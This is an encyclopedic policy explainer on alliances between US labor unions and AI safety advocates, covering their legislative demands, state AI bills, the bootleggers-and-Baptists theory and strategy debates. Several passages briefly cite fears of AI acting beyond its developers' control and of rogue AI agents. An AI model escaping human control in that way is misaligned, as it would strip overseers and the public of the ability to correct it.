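# Coalitions between labor unions and AI safety advocates

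## What unions and AI safety advocates each want from AI law

Since 2024, labor unions and AI safety advocates in the United States have supported some of the same AI bills, beginning with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. AI safety advocates are groups and people whose main aim is to prevent advanced AI from causing mass death, very large damage, or a lasting loss of human control. Both unions and safety advocates want more AI regulation than the country has, but they started from different worries, and most of the provisions they ask for are different.

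### Unions and the trades they represent

A union's basic tool is the contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won terms in 2023 requiring studios to get performers' consent and pay them before using AI to replicate their image. The Culinary Workers Union Local 226 got casinos to promise to notify workers before introducing new technology. Employers' lawyers push for wording that leaves decisions about AI to management and requires it only to notify the union and discuss the effects.

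When talks fail, a union can strike. AI was one of the main sticking points when SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023. Unions also lobby and turn out voters. In April 2026, Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, said organized labor would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*).

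Unions want AI laws partly because union contracts cover few workers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), told Bloomberg Government that only about 10% of American workers have a union and that without a law, unions must proceed "contract by contract, court by court." Unions also want laws because the law sets the terms of bargaining itself. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the AFL-CIO's technology arm and two other groups. The paper treats the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen the right to organize, as AI policy.

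The AFL-CIO is a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers. It lobbies, passes resolutions and coordinates campaigns, partly through state bodies such as the California Federation of Labor Unions. Member unions negotiate their own contracts and take their own positions, and the federation cannot order them to back a bill. Some large unions do not belong to it, including the Teamsters, who left in 2005.

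A union's view of AI depends largely on how AI affects its members' work. Software can now copy actors' performances, so SAG-AFTRA bargains over consent and payment. Teachers mostly encounter AI as a classroom tool that they may not have been trained to use. The AFT has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are putting $23 million over five years into free AI training for teachers, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). Drivers face a greater threat, since a self-driving truck does their whole job. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union accepts technology that improves work but will fight technology whose only purpose is to cut labor costs.

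Electricians are gaining from the data center boom, at least for now, because they wire the buildings. In Northern Virginia, that work has brought one local of the electricians' union longer hours and hundreds of new apprentices, Mills Rodrigo (2026) wrote in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Nationally, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. The construction unions' stake in that work has made the AFL-CIO's leaders slow to join public opposition to data centers.

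### AI safety advocates

The safety organizations are small by comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, has just over 35 full-time staff. Encode, which has worked on most of the state laws in this field, describes itself as a small advocacy team. It relies on grants and donations and refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies. The Future of Life Institute is one of its funders, so when both sign a letter, their signatures are not entirely independent.

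AI safety advocates fear that catastrophe could come from someone deliberately misusing a powerful AI system or from humans losing control of one. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, gave the usual examples of AI that exploits security flaws on its own, speeds up biological threats or acts in ways its developers can't foresee or control. The federation argued that these looked much less hypothetical in 2026. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

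This is why the advocates concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only a few companies build them, and advocates think that only models of this kind could do damage on such a scale. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives an idea of how narrow the target is. It covers general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm and whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the single steps of computer arithmetic. Catastrophic harm means at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

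- the death of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- property damage of $1 billion or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Above these thresholds, the developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues that victims cannot get that proof because it is inside the developers' labs. An employer's program for setting warehouse quotas or ranking job applicants would fall far below these thresholds, however unfair its results, yet unions complain most about programs like these.

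### Development rules and deployment rules

The two sets of worries lead to two kinds of law. Development rules govern how companies build AI models, and deployment rules govern how employers and others use them.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, includes a development rule that requires frontier AI companies to submit their safety practices to third-party audits. This rule binds developers even if no employer buys their models. The Teamsters pushed a deployment rule through the California legislature, a bill to ban self-driving trucks without a human driver aboard. The ban would have applied no matter who wrote the driving software, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill twice.

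California's SB 53 of 2025, a law about the risks of the most capable AI systems, is a development rule because its duties fall on the developer. Encode's *Our values and priorities* uses the word "deployment" in describing the law, but it uses the word as AI companies do, to mean the release of a model.

### What the unions have asked for

The fullest statement of labor's demands is the Workers First Initiative on AI, which the AFL-CIO launched in October 2025. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the initiative's principles under eight headings, starting with bargaining. The principles call for employers to negotiate over new technology before they adopt it, and for workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining if jobs are cut.

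Many of the federation's other demands concern management by software. It wants workers to know what data an employer collects about them, and it wants that collection to be opt-in. It wants a human to review automated decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and workers to be able to appeal them. It also wants workers to be free to override an AI system on their own professional judgment, especially where lives are at stake. The federation asks for whistleblower protection, testing of AI systems before and during use, and legal liability for both AI companies and employers. It wants public agencies to negotiate with their workforce before buying AI tools.

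Union demands are mostly rules for how AI is deployed, with two exceptions. The AFL-CIO wants developers to get creators' explicit consent and pay them before training AI on their work, and it wants unions to have a role in publicly funded AI research. Both demands concern how AI is built, but their aim is to protect livelihoods and make better tools for workers.

The second document is an April 28, 2026 letter to Congress, which the Economic Policy Institute published as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Forty organizations signed at first, including the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America. The letter proposes few specific clauses. Its signatories praise existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, and ask for a federal baseline centered on workers' rights.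 They oppose preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, and insist that the baseline be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states can go further.

Neither document contains a catastrophic-risk provision, meaning a clause that requires developers to assess, reduce, report or answer for catastrophic risk in particular. Neither mentions frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control. The AFL-CIO's principles come closest, because their demands for testing and liability cover harm to "the public" as well as to workers. A liability law based on these demands might well cover a catastrophe, but only as one harm among many. At the launch, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, called unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity," according to the AFL-CIO's press release, but no clause in the principles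 matches her remark.

Safety groups signed the April letter anyway, with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the original signatories and the Future of Life Institute joining by May 7. Labor groups had already supported a safety proposal. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA endorsed it alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The signatures show that each side can accept the other's language, but signing is a much smaller commitment than lobbying for the other's clauses.

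### What the safety groups have asked for

Encode's top priority is preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, followed by children's online safety and preventing extreme concentrations of power. It does not list jobs as a priority. To help prevent catastrophe, it backed California's SB 53, which requires frontier companies to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report AI risks. It also backed New York's RAISE Act, which adds a requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Encode considers disclosure the only part of SB 53 it would not give up. Under industry pressure, it dropped third-party audits in California, then lobbied for them in Illinois.

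The Future of Life Institute went further in its 2024 recommendations to the Senate, asking for a central federal authority over advanced general-purpose AI, stronger whistleblower protection and strict liability. It also says more about work than Encode does. Its *Policy and Research* page lists protecting American workers from job loss and replacement among its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan.

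### Where the demands meet

| Demand | Unions | AI safety advocates | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | For workers who report harms or misuse of AI | For AI companies' staff who report dangers | Shared |
| Transparency | Explanations of decisions about workers | Published safety measures, incident reports | Shared |
| Developer liability | For harm to workers and the public | For catastrophic harm, without proof of fault | Shared |
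| Opposition to preemption | Federal law as a minimum only | No preemption without strong federal rules | Shared |
| Bargaining, notice, human review | Central | Outside their main agenda | Compatible |
| Audits of frontier developers | Not in the AFL-CIO's principles | Central | Compatible |
| Employer liability | Yes | Future of Life Institute's model bill exempts deployers | Conflicting |
| Ban on superintelligence for now | Some endorse it; building trades profit from AI's growth | Several groups want it | Conflicting for some unions |

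Unions and AI safety advocates share demands that overlap less than their names suggest. Both want transparency, but a frontier developer's safety report doesn't tell a warehouse worker why a program cut a shift. Whistleblower protection is a closer match, because one statute could cover both a nurse who reports a faulty diagnostic tool and an engineer who reports a dangerous model. However, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Tech Policy Press published an argument for, is written for AI employees.

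Unions and AI safety advocates conflict less over liability than they appear to in the table. The institute's model bill exempts deployers, the businesses that put an AI model to use, from its new strict liability. It leaves existing negligence and product liability claims alone, so unions could support it and seek employer liability in another law. The two groups would conflict if they were negotiating a single bill that had to settle who pays for AI's harms.

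Preemption may be a harder issue. Encode objects to it "without a robust federal standard," and the Future of Life Institute (2026) objected to the White House's proposals as preemption "without meaningful guardrails." A strong enough federal law on frontier models could satisfy both conditions and still override state protections for workers. But both groups signed the April letter, which insists on a federal floor, so they have publicly backed labor's position too.

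### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Safety advocates use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, but unions often mean something else. In its press release for the Workers First Initiative, the AFL-CIO promised to fight for "strong AI safety policy" in the states, then discussed production quotas, privacy and jobs. When unions wrote to senators in 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department listed worker protections, mental health protections and consumer data guidelines among the states' "AI safety measures."

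The difference matters when interpreting polls. According to the AFL-CIO's press release, about 80% of Americans want strong government rules for "AI safety and data security." A safety group could cite the same figure, but it doesn't show whether respondents were thinking about bioweapons or the security of their bank details.

Some union leaders now use "AI safety" in the advocates' sense. In a September 2026 column, *AI safety must be the priority*, American Federation of Teachers president Weingarten wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (quoted in VitalLaw's *LABOR NEWS—AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*). Weingarten's December 1 post, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), called for a pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. It also complained that the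 race to build them is being run with too little regard for the economic security of everyday workers.

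## The theory of bootleggers and Baptists

Unions and AI safety advocates can back the same bill for different reasons. Economists who study regulation describe such alliances with the "bootleggers and Baptists" model, in which bootleggers support a rule because they stand to gain materially and Baptists support it on moral grounds. The names refer only to these roles, not to actual lawbreaking or religion. Since 2023, some technology investors have used the model to argue that people who ask for AI regulation are either naive or self-interested.

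### Sunday closing laws

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed regulations that other federal agencies had proposed. He expected to save the country a lot of money by teaching regulators some economics. But as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many regulators already knew the economics, and some companies feared he would succeed in removing costly rules in their own industries. He came to think that industry and labor both want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs," so his model included, from the start, workers who fear a new technology.

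Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the laws because they closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The story takes up only a few lines of the 1983 article. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, explained in a tribute in Boudreaux and Meiners' *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) that Yandle had grown up in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers who supported the churches' campaigns.

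In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described what each group contributes. The Baptists make the moral case in public, and the bootleggers quietly put some of their expected profits into politics. The bootleggers also rely on the Baptists to see that the law is enforced, because churchgoers can complain to the sheriff about a bar that opens on a Sunday more easily than bootleggers can.

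A politician can easily satisfy both bootleggers and Baptists with a single vote, defending it on moral grounds while still accepting the bootleggers' money. Regulators are content too, because anyone can check whether a bar is closed. The 1983 article hardly mentions voters, as Dwight Lee pointed out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Yandle partly filled this gap in 1999, when he wrote that a moral appeal lets voters feel better about themselves in the voting booth.

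### How closely the partners work together

Yandle later wrote a book with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith. Smith and Yandle (2014), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, distinguished four ways in which the two roles can combine, which Mitch Kokai summarized in Carolina Journal:

- **Covert:** Bootleggers use the Baptists' language themselves. Yandle's 1999 article has a good example. In 1998, corn growers were defending a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, and they began to praise ethanol as a remedy for global warming.
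- **Noncooperative:** Both groups pursue the same rule without working together. When the government restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl, environmentalists got their habitat and the timber company Weyerhaeuser got higher lumber prices. The rules covered 320,000 acres of the company's own land but put more than five million acres of federal timberland out of loggers' reach. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81% in a year.
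- **Cooperative:** Bootleggers support Baptist groups directly, for example with money.
- **Coordinated:** A politician assembles the coalition. Smith and Yandle's main case is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In their account, President Obama kept reshaping the bill to win over parts of the health industry while criticizing the industry in public.

Smith and Yandle added that vague goals help bootleggers. If everyone agrees on "reform" but nobody has settled what it means, the people with money at stake can decide the details.

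### What the model predicts

The model makes three predictions about a rule that both groups support. One partner's gains should be concentrated enough to make lobbying worthwhile for each member. The moral partner should follow the details of the bill less closely than the partner who profits. Where the two would have written the rule differently, the final version should favor the partner who profits.

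In a 2015 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Lee explained why companies study the details of a law more closely than environmentalists do. Clean air benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to get it, so few environmentalists have a private reason to study an emissions bill. A company that will profit from one clause has a strong reason to study it. The Baptists in Yandle's story watch whether the bars close, but they are less likely to ask why the law bans selling alcohol on Sunday but not drinking it. Some of them would have liked to ban both, but the bootleggers would have lost their customers if drinking had been banned.

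Yandle is therefore suspicious when a rule requires a particular technology instead of a result, or treats new firms more strictly than old ones. His favorite case is the 1977 requirement that new coal plants install scrubbers, whichever coal they burned. Another case, in the 2020 volume, is the tire-pressure warning light. Consumer advocate Ralph Nader had argued for tire monitoring on safety grounds for decades, and the companies that made the sensors could sell far more of them once the law required one in every car.

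These clues suggest that a bootlegger was at work, but they don't prove it. Yandle's 1983 article contains a rival explanation for the same rules, which is that regulators like simple, uniform requirements because they are cheap to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Telling the explanations apart requires finding out who asked for the clause.

### Unions as bootleggers

In the most obvious application to AI, unions want to protect jobs and safety groups supply a grander reason for the same law. At least the part about unions is right for many deployment rules. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters have backed a bill that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, according to PYMNTS. The bill would directly benefit the union by requiring a job in every vehicle. It also has the form that Yandle would look for, because it requires a person in the vehicle. A performance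 standard would instead set a maximum crash rate and let any truck that met it drive itself.

Other professions can ask for similar clauses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would become a chokepoint where teachers, lawyers, doctors and other threatened groups could lobby. It imagines a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Oregon's nurses' association championed a milder law, which forbids AI from using the title "nurse." Nurses gain less from this law because it reserves only the title for them.

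A law can also be worth more to a union than a contract. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) describes the protections in screenwriters' and actors' contracts as temporary wins that government policy could make permanent. The paper favors this, but permanent protections are also the kind of material gain that the model is about.

Unions can offer politicians their support in return, and unlike bootleggers, they can do so publicly. *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other early primary states publicly told Governor Newsom that he would have to be tougher on AI companies if he wanted their support for a presidential run in 2028. They wanted limits on AI in the workplace and protection against job losses.

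AI safety groups do not fit the role of the Baptists for most of these rules. The moral argument for requiring a human in the truck is about preventing crashes, and the argument for requiring a nurse is about protecting patients, so neither depends on a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

It is hard to see what unions gain from the bills that safety groups care about most. The safety reports that developers file under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act do not protect the jobs of drivers or teachers. SB 53's whistleblower protection does benefit workers, but only those at AI companies. For the same reason, it is hard to explain SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 as self-interest.

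The unions could plausibly want something outside the bill's text, such as a precedent for regulating the industry or the safety groups' help with a later workplace bill. But a promise of later help is an ordinary trade of favors, and it would leave the first bill's wording as the safety groups wanted it, which is the opposite of what Yandle's model predicts.

Safety groups are also atypical Baptists because they read bills closely. The Future of Life Institute wrote numerical thresholds into its model bill, and Encode knew which clause of SB 53 it would not give up. Safety groups are more likely than a union to notice a changed definition in rules on frontier AI.

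Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that rapid job losses could turn labor movements around the world against AI, and that safety advocates should use this anger to win an international ban. They want the ban to cover frontier research, because a ban on deployment alone would leave developers free to build more dangerous systems and wait for the politics to change. Workers would support the ban to protect their jobs, and would reduce the risk of extinction only "incidentally."

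Here the moral partner uses the material one. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that advocates might have to let automation hurt people first, since workers who lose little will not mobilize. They concede that this is ethically dubious and might fail if people found out. It would also be a strange bargain for unions, because their members would suffer the job losses and employers could still use the models that caused them under a research ban.

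No safety group appears to have adopted this strategy, but the Future of Life Institute's chair helped organize the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which brought unions together with faith groups and conservatives such as Steve Bannon. In Smith and Yandle's scheme, either bootleggers support the Baptists or a politician organizes both.

### AI companies as bootleggers

Marc Andreessen assigned the roles differently. He cofounded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely believe it could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source software. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected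 cartel," in which nobody could enter the business without fleets of lawyers.

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, and that those banks are now much larger. This is weak evidence for his claim about motives. Big banks could have grown because they wrote the law to suit themselves, because compliance happened to cost small banks more, or for reasons mostly unrelated to the law.

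Yandle took a similar view of a May 2023 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the Senate for an agency to grant and revoke licenses for powerful AI systems. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, Yandle wrote that Altman was speaking as both a Baptist and a potential bootlegger. The appeal might be altruistic, but a company that helped set the standards for everyone else would have an advantage over later entrants.

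Established companies fit the role of bootleggers in licensing because the terms of a licensing rule benefit them. The rule keeps out anyone without a license, and established companies can more easily afford to apply for one.

The state laws that safety groups have won since then, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put their main duties on the developers of the most capable models and require little or nothing of a startup that trains a small one. They are strictest with the largest firms, the opposite of Yandle's clue, which was a rule that treats newcomers more strictly than established firms. The liability that the Future of Life Institute proposes would suit incumbents even less. Yandle observed in 1999 that industries cannot build a cartel around court-made law, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. A rule that sends AI developers to court without a negligence defense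 would expose them to much the same uncertainty.

Several big AI companies are paying to prevent regulation, which is also awkward for Andreessen's claim that it would serve them as a cartel. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Meta and Google among the opponents of SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill too, although the list mistakenly counts it as a supporter. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's own firm have founded super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money, to help elect candidates who favor the industry.

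In *The Precautionary Empire*, Collin McCune of a16z (2025) renewed the bootleggers-and-Baptists charge against SB 1047, the RAISE Act and California's AB 1018. His best argument is that a trillion-dollar company can pay for compliance lawyers and audits that would ruin a small one. He also says that some versions of SB 1047 would have reached research labs and hobbyists. That is a reasonable complaint about a badly drawn threshold, but the remedy is to draw it better. McCune also claims that the advocacy groups' funders often profit from slowing down competitors, but he names no funder, and Encode, at least, takes no money from corporations.

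Individual companies could still gain. Anthropic is listed as a supporter of SB 1047. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results would spend little to comply with a law requiring both, while a less careful competitor would spend more. This would give the more careful developer an advantage, though a much smaller one than membership in a cartel would.

Under Yandle's model, auditors also stand to benefit, though Andreessen and McCune overlook them. Illinois now requires third-party audits of frontier developers, which puts the firms that sell them in a position similar to that of the companies that made tire-pressure sensors. It would be useful to know how auditors lobby over who may carry out audits and how often audits must happen.

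### Unions as Baptists

Unions also make moral arguments. In April 2026, leaders of many of the country's biggest unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs" who want to replace people (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Several labor groups endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. As Dawn reported, its 34 principles range from keeping humans in charge to protecting human experience and liberty, and most of that is not about wages.

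Some researchers think AI safety should include the moral case for workers. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work. In their account, it is the AI companies that seek favors from government, through lobbying and control of training data. They want workers and other groups to have more say in policy so that the companies cannot capture it.

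A proposed licensing system that would pay creators whose work companies use to train AI shows why it is difficult to assign a union to one role. The moral argument for the system may be sound, but artists would also receive the money, so a union that campaigned for it would be acting as both Baptist and bootlegger. The same union could also support an incident-reporting law from which its members gained nothing.

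Smith and Yandle define Baptists by an "avowed" moral purpose, so any union that makes a moral argument qualifies. This test is too loose, since covert bootleggers make moral arguments too. A union's support for policies that could hurt its own interests is more informative. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union called for a pause on the riskiest frontier systems, which is modest evidence of conviction because it may have jeopardized AI companies' funding for teacher training. The AFL-CIO's slowness to oppose the data centers that its construction unions build is evidence against such conviction.

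### Objections to the model

Motives are hard to observe, and most people have several. Yandle acknowledged this when he asked of Altman's altruism, "who can know?" Andreessen was less cautious and wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links and found Stanford researchers studying the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Andreessen's standard would also make bootleggers of union staff and investors like himself, so it is too broad to be useful.

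The best reply is that the model doesn't depend on knowing people's motives. An analyst can read the bill, work out who would gain from each clause and see what those people did to get it included. A union official may sincerely care about road safety and also want the jobs, but a clause requiring a human operator will have the same effect whatever the official's motives.

A second complaint is that the label fits any alliance. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. Smith said in *Author Interview* (2014) that failing to see a bootlegger doesn't mean there isn't one. If finding a bootlegger confirms the theory and failing to find one doesn't refute it, no evidence can count against it. McKenzie remembered that the argument seemed "too neat and settled" to colleagues, who asked what was wrong with it.

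The label fits the opponents of AI regulation. Andreessen's firm has money in AI startups, and his essay calls the development of AI a "moral obligation." Lee had argued that hardly any organized interest lobbies for less government, because each can do better by asking for a special favor. The industry's super PACs look like an exception. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Susan Dudley (2018) applied the theory to her own years in government and found that the moral arguments that succeed vary a great deal between administrations. So we learn very little from calling an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" until someone names the clause and the person who profits from it.

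A rule can be good even if some of its supporters profit from it. Lee accepts this for defense and environmental protection. He writes that contractors and regulated firms raise the cost of both but also get the government to do more, so nobody can tell in advance whether the public ends up with more protection or less. Andreessen himself says that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. The Teamsters' interest in requiring human operators in trucks is a good reason to check the crash figures, but whether trucks need operators depends on how often they crash without them.

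### Evidence that would count against it

Arkansas offers an almost literal test of the model. Many of its counties ban alcohol sales, and Jeremy Horpedahl studied who opposed attempts to lift the bans, describing his work in a 2021 Cato Institute article. The Baptists were churches, and the bootleggers were mostly owners of liquor stores just across the county or state line, who would lose customers if the dry county began to sell alcohol. Horpedahl had direct evidence of the alliance from newsletters, press reports and the archives of the state ethics commission, so he did not have to infer it from the result.

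In *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (University of Central Arkansas, 2020), Horpedahl counted 21 countywide attempts to legalize alcohol sales since 1993. Only ten gathered enough signatures to reach the ballot, and voters approved all ten. The stores and churches may have helped keep the other attempts off the ballot, but they defeated none that reached a vote.

A study of Kentucky offers weaker support for the theory. Fernandez, Gohmann and Pinkston (2015) found that a county's share of Baptists influenced whether it prohibited alcohol, and called this consistent with the model. It is, but it is equally consistent with Baptists having had this influence without any bootleggers.

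For AI bills, useful evidence would come from cases where a group's material interest conflicts with its stated reasons. One such case is a side deal, in which a partner drops or weakens its support for the shared bill because it has won a separate concession.

| Casting | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Unions as bootleggers | They leave when drafters remove a clause that protects jobs | They spend money and staff time on a bill that has no such clause |
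| AI companies as bootleggers | They lobby for licenses, or for costs that fall hardest on new firms | They lobby against the bill, and its duties exempt small firms |
| Unions as Baptists | They stay with a bill that costs some members work | They accept a side deal on jobs and drop the bill |

An endorsement alone isn't enough to decide any of these cases, because signing a letter takes a union almost no effort. Opposition can also mislead, because a company may publicly fight a first draft and then negotiate amendments that leave it better off than its competitors. The comparison therefore has to include the final text.

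## Arguments for and against the alliance, and a model of who sets its agenda

Yandle's model predicts that the partner who profits will gain more from a shared bill because it reads the clauses more closely. People who argue about whether AI safety advocates should ally with unions often similarly expect unions to gain more, but simply because unions have far more members and votes. Most of this debate has been among safety advocates and the organizers trying to recruit them.

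### Leicht's three strategies

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025) that jobs would push aside every other question in AI policy. He was writing as companies released the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He argued that people notice when they or their friends lose work, that fear of losing it changes how they vote, and that politicians have long practice at promising jobs. He had already seen a sign of this at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, where executives promised scientific breakthroughs but reporters kept asking about unemployment.

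If he was right, safety groups would need a position on jobs whether or not they cared about the issue. Leicht described three strategies and the downside of each.

Safety advocates could ally with the workers and industries that AI threatens, as they did when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. Such an alliance suits anyone who wants to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up, but it also makes it harder to persuade officials who like the technology, such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, that safety rules belong in a pro-technology program.

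Safety advocates could instead ally with AI's promoters. Many advocates expect AI to bring enormous benefits if it goes well, so they agree with the promoters about more than it might seem from their quarrels. But if voters turn against AI, they may turn against safety advocates too.

Staying out means offering technical proposals to both parties and joining neither. But the bigger safety proposals, such as slowing development or creating international bodies, are politically difficult, and no politician has much reason to take them on if they don't serve some larger cause. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because a few organizations that take sides can make the whole field look partisan.

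Leicht expected AI safety groups to differ on whether to work with labor, and they have. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed labor's April 2026 letter to Congress, so AI safety groups can no longer say that the whole field is staying out.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that programmers had put up little resistance to the automation of their own work, and that all of this was small compared with what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do. Leicht replied that the tools of early 2025 had not yet displaced many programmers. He also argued that politics would decide which safety measures were feasible, however large the stakes. The second reply is stronger, because even someone who cares only about extinction needs votes to pass a law to prevent it.

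### The junior partner

Later in 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued against building a popular movement for AI safety. He believed that catastrophic risk alone could not attract a mass following, so a movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of tech companies. He thought these causes would then take over the movement.

His reason is that movements hold together around fixed demands, while safety advocates have to keep changing theirs as the technology changes. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, would already be out of date. (The Future of Life Institute's model bill starts at ten times that figure.) Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths. AI safety advocates would find it hard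 to explain new demands to their followers because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026), Shakeel Hashim called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He also quoted Leicht's warning that environmental and labor groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies," so they will prevail over safety advocates when there are trade-offs. Hashim's main evidence was the launch of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction, where Sanders talked at length about the risk of extinction while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs.

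This evidence comes from speeches on a bill that Hashim himself gave virtually no chance of passing. It shows which worries politicians expect voters to share, but not that a larger partner has ever removed a catastrophic-risk provision from a bill to make room for its own provisions.

Other critics worry about what allies believe. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, said that people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm a broad alliance. His example was the argument over how much water data centers use.

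*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that safety advocates must engage in politics, since they want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties. But it argues that every position they take on an unrelated subject reduces their credibility with people who don't already agree with them. By this test, a safety group may lobby alongside a union for whistleblower protection but shouldn't endorse the union's views on immigration. Job protections are harder to classify because, although they aren't needed to prevent a catastrophe, a union may ask for them in return for its help.

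Leicht argued against a movement, but not against working with unions. He recommended narrow organizations that each speak credibly for one constituency, and he gave labor as an example. One of his fears was that officials would dismiss a movement as astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign set up by funders. They could not credibly make that charge against a union with dues-paying members and elected officers.

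### Replies to the junior-partner argument

Alex McCoy works on the left-wing side of the coalition at the advocacy group Humans First. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argued that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that take part will shape the result. If the safety community stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out," which implies that even a small part in a coalition is better than none.

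John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads" to reach people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a comparison that supports him. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing is easier than marching, so the numbers exaggerate the difference in support, but the petitioners also got what they wanted when the project fell through.

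The Centre for Future Generations also concluded, in *From catastrophic to concrete*, that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges advocates to meet people in unions, churches and town halls.

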